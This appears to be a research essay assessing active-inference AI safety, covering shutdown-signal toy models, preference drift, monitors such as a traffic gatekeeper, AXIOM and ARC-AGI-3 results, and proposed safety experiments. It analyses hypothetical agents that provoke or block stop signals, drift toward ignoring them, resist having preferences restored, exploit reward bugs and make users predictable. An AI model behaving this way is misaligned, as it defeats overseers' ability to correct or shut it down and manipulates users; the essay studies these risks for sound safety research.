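The designers could describe the outcomes in more detail, with preferences of 0.495 for finishing without a signal, 0.495 for shutting down after one, and 0.01 for finishing despite one. The agent then accepts with probability 0.98, even when accepting means certain shutdown. But if the staff normally send a signal on only 10% of days, the agent can improve its score from 0.38 to 0.01 by provoking them to send one on half of all days.

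Suppose the designers then set the preferences to 0.891, 0.099 and 0.01 to match the usual 10%. The agent no longer gains from provoking the staff. But if the staff become worried and start sending signals on half of all days, the agent's score is 0.52, and blocking the signals would lower it to 0.12. The agent would gain from blocking the signals just when the staff had the most reason to send them. Further preferences could penalize provoking or blocking the staff, but the designers would have to think of adding them, and the agent would have to recognize when they applied.

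Wen also relies on a hierarchy in which agents pass preferences down to lower agents, with human values at the top. According to Wen, errors cannot spread beyond a lower agent's Markov blanket without approval from above. But a harmful instruction can pass through a Markov blanket as easily as a harmless one. An approval step might well stop it, but engineers could add the same step to any other kind of AI.

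Wen expects agents under evolutionary pressure to develop self-preservation, and recommends watching for "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out". Wen hopes to limit this behaviour by making agents express all their goals in readable language. In *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, Roman Leventov equates minimizing expected free energy with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with almost any goal to resist shutdown and acquire resources. Leventov suggests that an agent which believes it is a free energy minimizer may put that belief above any preferences its designers gave it to keep it aligned.

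Both authors identify a real danger, but minimizing expected free energy does not always mean staying on. An agent that prefers to be off will minimize it by shutting down. Agents that prefer long-lasting results, as most useful ones would, have a reason to stay on, but so do reinforcement-learning agents with the same goals.

### Changing the world to fit the predictions

Kulveit and colleagues forecast that language models may learn to change the world to match their predictions, which is almost the opposite of Wen's hope. They thought this could happen even if nobody intended it, but AI designed for active inference is meant to act this way. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues extend the idea to groups. They write that maximizing model evidence means making the world as predictable as possible, and that this works best when agents share a model, so that each can predict the others.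 They present this as mutual understanding, but an assistant could also make its users easier to predict by narrowing what they see or encouraging their existing habits. Friston and colleagues mention the loss of a healthy diversity of perspectives as something to avoid, and note that some simulated agents that could choose whom to listen to formed echo chambers.

Friston and colleagues could reply that their agents are also curious, and that expected free energy does not simply favour predictable situations. In the shutdown example, the agent with equal preferences chose the plan whose outcome it could not predict. But an agent's curiosity about a person fades once it can predict them, and the agent can satisfy that curiosity by provoking reactions as well as by asking questions.

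How serious the worry is depends partly on where the agent's preferences come from. If designers give an agent a preference for varied opinions among its users, it has a reason to preserve that variety. An agent whose preferences reflect what it has usually observed has a reason to avoid or remove anything unusual. The SMiRL agents of Berseth and colleagues had a similar objective, since they received more reward for familiar states.

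### Whether preferences can drift

VERSES considers it an advantage that an agent's model can change, and with it the agent's idea of balance. Wen adds that people's preferences change over time, so an agent with a fixed goal would gradually stop serving them. Both are good reasons to let an agent's preferences change, but the changes could also make those preferences worse.

Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn which outcomes they can achieve and then adopt those outcomes as their preferences. They tried this in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into holes. Without a reward, agents could come to prefer the holes. Sajid and colleagues describe this as an agent settling into its niche, and point out that a reinforcement-learning researcher might consider the niche "reward minimising". *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*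 (2021) presents a more advanced agent, Pepper, that also learns its preferences without reward.

A version of the bookshop agent could drift in the same way. Suppose it can't switch itself off and starts with preferences of 0.5 for "done" and 0.5 for "off", stored as a tally of five imaginary past cases of each. After each task, it adds the outcome to the tally. If the staff have no reason to interrupt it, the tally after 15 tasks is 20 to 5, and its preference for "done" is 0.8. At that level, accepting and ignoring a signal score the same. After one more task, the agent favours ignoring the signal, even though nobody has tampered with it and nothing has gone wrong in the shop. If it had started with 500 imaginary cases of each outcome, the change would have taken just over 1,500 tasks.

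Designers could fix the preferences that matter most for safety and let the rest change. Wen proposes seed preferences with unchangeable safety constraints, and tests of how far agents drift from their original constraints. But the same design lets a high-level agent create new agents with different preferences when prediction errors persist. The safety constraints would hold only if every new agent inherited them and interpreted their wording the same way. Designers also can't easily correct a fixed preference if they got it wrong.

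An agent could also learn preferences from people instead of from its own history. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, infer preferences from expert behaviour and describe this as a new approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from what people do. An agent that learned this way would be less likely to adopt a goal merely because it had often achieved that goal before. But experts mainly demonstrate what to do when a task goes normally. For example, a bookseller who has never had to stop halfway through an order provides no examples of how to respond to a stop signal.

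In *The Missing Reward*, Wen concedes that "autonomous agents forming their own objectives raise value alignment concerns" and calls for releasing them in stages with careful monitoring. Whoever monitors an agent would need to be able to compare its current preferences with its original ones and restore the originals. An agent that already favoured ignoring stop signals might resist having its original preferences restored.

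## What tests of active-inference systems show about safety

Published tests of active-inference systems mostly measure performance and how much data and computing the systems need. One group measured harm by counting crashes in simulated traffic, but left out the part of expected free energy that distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning. Nobody appears to have tested whether an active-inference agent exploits fewer flaws in its goals, or accepts correction more readily, than a standard agent of similar ability.

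### A gatekeeper for simulated traffic

The traffic simulation comes from Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*. They add a gatekeeper instead of trying to make the agent's own goals safe. This separate program predicts where the agent's current policy will lead, scores the results against preferences that people have chosen, and changes the policy if the risk is too high. The agent has no access to these preferences, which should make flaws in them harder to exploit.

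The gatekeeper's score is called cumulative risk exposure:

risk = Σ γᵗ Gₜ

Gₜ is the free energy of the outcomes predicted t steps ahead, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The preferences come from a loss L, which is higher for worse outcomes:

P(L) = e^(−βL) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how strongly the preferences favour low losses. If people consider a loss of 0 to be 100 times as desirable as a loss of 10, β is ln(100)/10, or 0.46. A policy with a 10% chance of a loss of 10, and otherwise no loss, then scores 0.46 nats worse than a policy with no risk.

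Walters and colleagues offer two versions of G. One is expected free energy, which favours policies that would teach the agent something. The other penalizes a policy for the information it is expected to provide. They suggest using this version when unexpected behaviour would be dangerous. It would discourage the AI assistant in the earlier example from adding an unknown substance to a valuable sample just to find out what the substance is, but it would also penalize identifying the substance by a harmless method.

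The experiment used neither version in full. The gatekeepers could observe all the traffic, and the researchers assumed that the preferences were correct, so they dropped the information term. They point out that what remains is identical to expected utility with a discount for later steps. An engineer could therefore have built the same gatekeeper without knowing about the free energy principle.

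The simulated highway had 24 vehicles, 12 of them background traffic. The other 12 drove in one of two styles, each with fixed rules. "Hotshot" vehicles tailgated and changed lanes aggressively, while "Defensive" ones were more cautious. The loss depended on collisions, on how far a vehicle was from its target speed, and on how closely and quickly it approached others. A vehicle with a gatekeeper started as a Hotshot, and the gatekeeper then controlled its style as follows:

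1. Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and estimated the risk.
2. It replaced its own estimate with the average for its neighbourhood.
3. If the average rose above 2.2, it switched the vehicle to Defensive driving. If the average fell below 1.8, it switched back.

Walters and colleagues ran each condition 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps:

| Vehicles of interest | Crashes |
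|---|---|
| All 12 Hotshot | Most |
| 4 with gatekeepers, 8 Hotshot | Slightly fewer |
| All 12 with gatekeepers | As few as all-Defensive in the first half, more later |
| All 12 Defensive | Fewest |

With 12 gatekeepers, the average loss around step 25 was well below the loss for either fixed style. The vehicles kept close to their target speed, as Hotshots did, but drove almost as safely as Defensive ones. For most of the run, only 10% to 40% of them were in Defensive mode.

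This is reasonable evidence that a monitor with good predictions can make fast driving less dangerous. But the gatekeepers could simulate the traffic directly instead of having to learn how it behaves, which is an unusual advantage. Walters and colleagues also did not test a simpler rule, such as driving defensively whenever the gap ahead is short, so it is unclear how much the forecasts helped. And because the vehicles followed fixed rules, none could have learned to exploit the gatekeeper's preferences, even if those preferences had been visible.

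The same gatekeeper could supervise a reinforcement-learning agent or, as the researchers suggest, a human driver. Its success is therefore better evidence for supervising agents of any design than for building them on active inference.

### AXIOM and its games

VERSES's best-known test used an agent that learns and that does take information gain into account. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe a system of the same name that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network. It has four parts:

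- One groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
- Another sorts the objects into types, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one ball applies to similar balls.
- A third contains a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing.
- The last predicts an object's next motion and the player's reward, using the object's type, its nearest neighbour and the player's action.

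AXIOM adds a new entry to a part when no existing entry explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it also tries to merge entries in the last part, which can turn several records of losing points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen into one general rule. It chooses actions by simulating many possible sequences and picking the one with the best combination of expected reward and information gain.

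Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they made with the help of a language model. The games consist of single-coloured shapes, and each agent gets 10,000 steps to learn and play. One rival was DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent from Google DeepMind that also learns a model of its world. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
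|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat its rivals by a wide margin in four games. In Cross it did clearly worse than DreamerV3, even allowing for variation between runs, although Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game.

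AXIOM is also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters against DreamerV3's 420 million. It took 0.27 to 0.55 seconds per step to update its model and plan, compared with about 1.04 seconds for DreamerV3. VERSES advertised a larger advantage in total computing time, about 10 minutes against 370. Most of that difference comes from the number of steps each agent needed to learn, which VERSES put at 3,175 for AXIOM and 24,207 for DreamerV3.

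These savings are impressive, but the games suit AXIOM because they contain a few distinct objects that move in simple ways, which is exactly what its four parts can describe. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built in these assumptions by hand, and they leave more complicated games such as Minecraft for later.

None of the scores measures safety. AXIOM's goal in each game is the game's reward, so the test doesn't show whether goals based on balance are self-limiting. If a bug gave points for sitting in a corner, AXIOM would have the same reason as DreamerV3 to sit there.

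The version without information gain is more relevant to safety. It had a higher average reward in eight of the ten games, by 61 points in Cross. Heins and colleagues explain that the drive for information can lead the agent into informative states that lose points. The assistant with the unlabelled bottle had the same problem. Information gain did help in Bounce, but these results count against the idea that active inference makes agents cautious by default.

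There is also some evidence that readable models are useful. For instance, someone can plot where on the screen AXIOM expects to lose points. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM mistook them for new types of object, and its score dropped until it had relearned how they behaved. The researchers could prevent this by having it identify objects by shape alone. But they had designed both the model and the disturbance. They did not study the harder question of whether an outsider could find an unexpected fault, and find it faster than in DreamerV3.

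VERSES's own research pages also focus on performance. Besides the games, *Active Inference Research* lists a test of household robots that rearrange objects. On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations, so it is unlikely to run the missing safety tests. Research continues elsewhere on a small scale. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a Pong-like game as a step beyond the even simpler environments common in the field. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, makes an engineering case for robots based on active inference but states that the paper does not benchmark them against existing methods.

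### Whether ordinary networks can explore

Proponents also argue that mainstream AI lacks something it needs to explore. If that were true, developers would have a reason to adopt active inference whatever they thought of its safety. In VERSES's interview series *Karl's Corner* (2025), Friston said that language models "simply do not have this future pointing aspect". He argued that they can predict what comes next but cannot choose actions to get the information they need. In his view, a language model would have to issue the prompts itself to be an agent.

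ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, is a good way to check this claim. Its turn-based games use a 64-by-64 grid and come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to act to find out what the objects do and how to win. The score for each level compares the number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

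At first the results seemed to support the proponents. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best verified score of a frontier model on non-public games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. But in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's language model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to the model. In the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

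So mainstream networks can explore, at least in games like these. Software outside the model connects their actions to their observations, but AXIOM also depends on a program that carries out its moves and returns the next image. In both cases the agent chooses the action, and the action determines what it observes next, which is close to what Friston asked for.

The efficiency argument holds up better. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

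In the standard setup, the model carries forward notes that people can read. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it produced much higher scores. It included other changes, such as compression of long conversations, so the hidden reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that requiring readable memory could lower performance, and an active-inference agent that kept its beliefs in ordinary language might have the same problem.

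No active-inference system appears to have a verified score on ARC-AGI-3. VERSES's *Research Summary* describes Gameworld 10k as directly relevant to the test but gives no score on it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), which the test inspired, presents simulations in which an agent chooses actions to rule out possible rules until it finds the right one. Two other projects report high scores under easier or different conditions:

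- AIX Global Innovations' *ARC AGI Benchmark* reports 95% on three public games for Seed IQ, a commercial system that the company describes as minimizing free energy. The company also calls the failures of mainstream networks structural, a claim that GPT-6 Astra's results have overtaken.
- Oliveira (2026), in *F3-AGI v4.0*, reports 89.44% on five home-made games modelled on ARC-AGI-3. On the much older ARC-AGI-1, the same system solved 57 of 400 puzzles, though it took less than two seconds per puzzle without a graphics processor. Its "free energy" adds up prediction error, program length and a virtual energy cost, so it is a loss function of the programmer's choosing.

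The 25 public games are poor evidence. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) found that simple strategies could solve all of them, and that a single blind move was enough for ten.

Liew's own agent is one of the few tested systems that resemble Wen's proposed combination of active inference and a language model. It uses a very small language model, which writes down a guess about the rules and what is still uncertain. The agent tries out actions until the uncertainty is low enough, checks its guess, and then plans. The literature on active inference was one of several inspirations for the design. The agent solved 4 of the 25 public games, including two of Seed IQ's three, but it seems to have won one of these by accident with its first move. A version that wasn't allowed to explore scored zero, but this isn't strong evidence for exploration because its planner did not act without a written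 guess. A slightly larger model solved one of the games without exploring.

This agent also shows a problem with written beliefs. It measures uncertainty by the length of the text the model writes under the heading "uncertain", so a model with a terse style would count as confident. Liew calls this a weak measure and has not shown that it tracks how often the model is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues used a different method, in which ordinary language models write a game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. The researchers report about 99% on the public games. The program is an explicit model of the game that people can inspect, and the method doesn't use expected free energy. If such models turn out to be safer, active inference would not be the only way to get them.

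### A fair comparison

Wen proposed measuring safety on the ARC puzzles, the older tests in the same series. The experiments would measure whether agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints, and how humanlike their written reasoning is. Wen also called for comparing them with reinforcement-learning agents on the same safety measures. No results from these experiments appear to have been published by early December 2026.

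Some of the comparison would be fairly easy to run because AXIOM's code is public and researchers can modify the Gameworld games. For example, an experimenter could add a bug to Bounce that gives a point for touching one corner of the screen, without playing, and count how often AXIOM, AXIOM without information gain, and DreamerV3 each exploit it.

The agents should first reach the same score in the normal game, even if DreamerV3 needs many more steps. Otherwise an unskilled agent might look safe only because it never found the bug. The experimenter should also record which agents found the bug, since an agent that finds it and doesn't exploit it is more reassuring than one that never finds it.

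A test of whether active inference limits an agent's goals would need to give an active-inference agent and a reinforcement-learning agent the same goal. One such pair could aim for as many points as possible and another for exactly 20. If both agents in the second pair stop at 20, the set point would explain why they stopped. For other preferences, the reinforcement-learning agent's reward could be ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the active-inference agent's preferences assign to observation o. Any remaining difference would then have to come from how the agents learn and plan.

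Adding a stop signal to the game would test how agents respond to correction. The game could also include one object that blocks the signal and another that triggers it, so that the experimenter could count how often each agent ignores, blocks or triggers the signal. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with several sets of preferences, because a small change in preferences can reverse an agent's response.

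To test readability, the experimenter could plant a false belief in half of the trained agents, such as the belief that a harmless object lowers the score. Inspectors who had not built the agents would try to identify the faulty ones and predict their next moves. They would also need good tools for examining DreamerV3's network, or the comparison would mostly measure how much work had gone into the tools.

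In tests of hybrid systems, the active-inference version and the ordinary version should also use the same language model, tools, computing budget and safety instructions. Otherwise, as with the OpenLife agents, it would be hard to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the prompt.

All this requires more runs than most existing studies used. If a standard agent exploited the bug in 10% of runs and an active-inference agent in 5%, it would take about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty runs without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. VERSES quotes a price of $0.66 for AXIOM to learn a game and $25.54 for DreamerV3. At those prices, 430 runs of each would cost about $11,300, less than the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.
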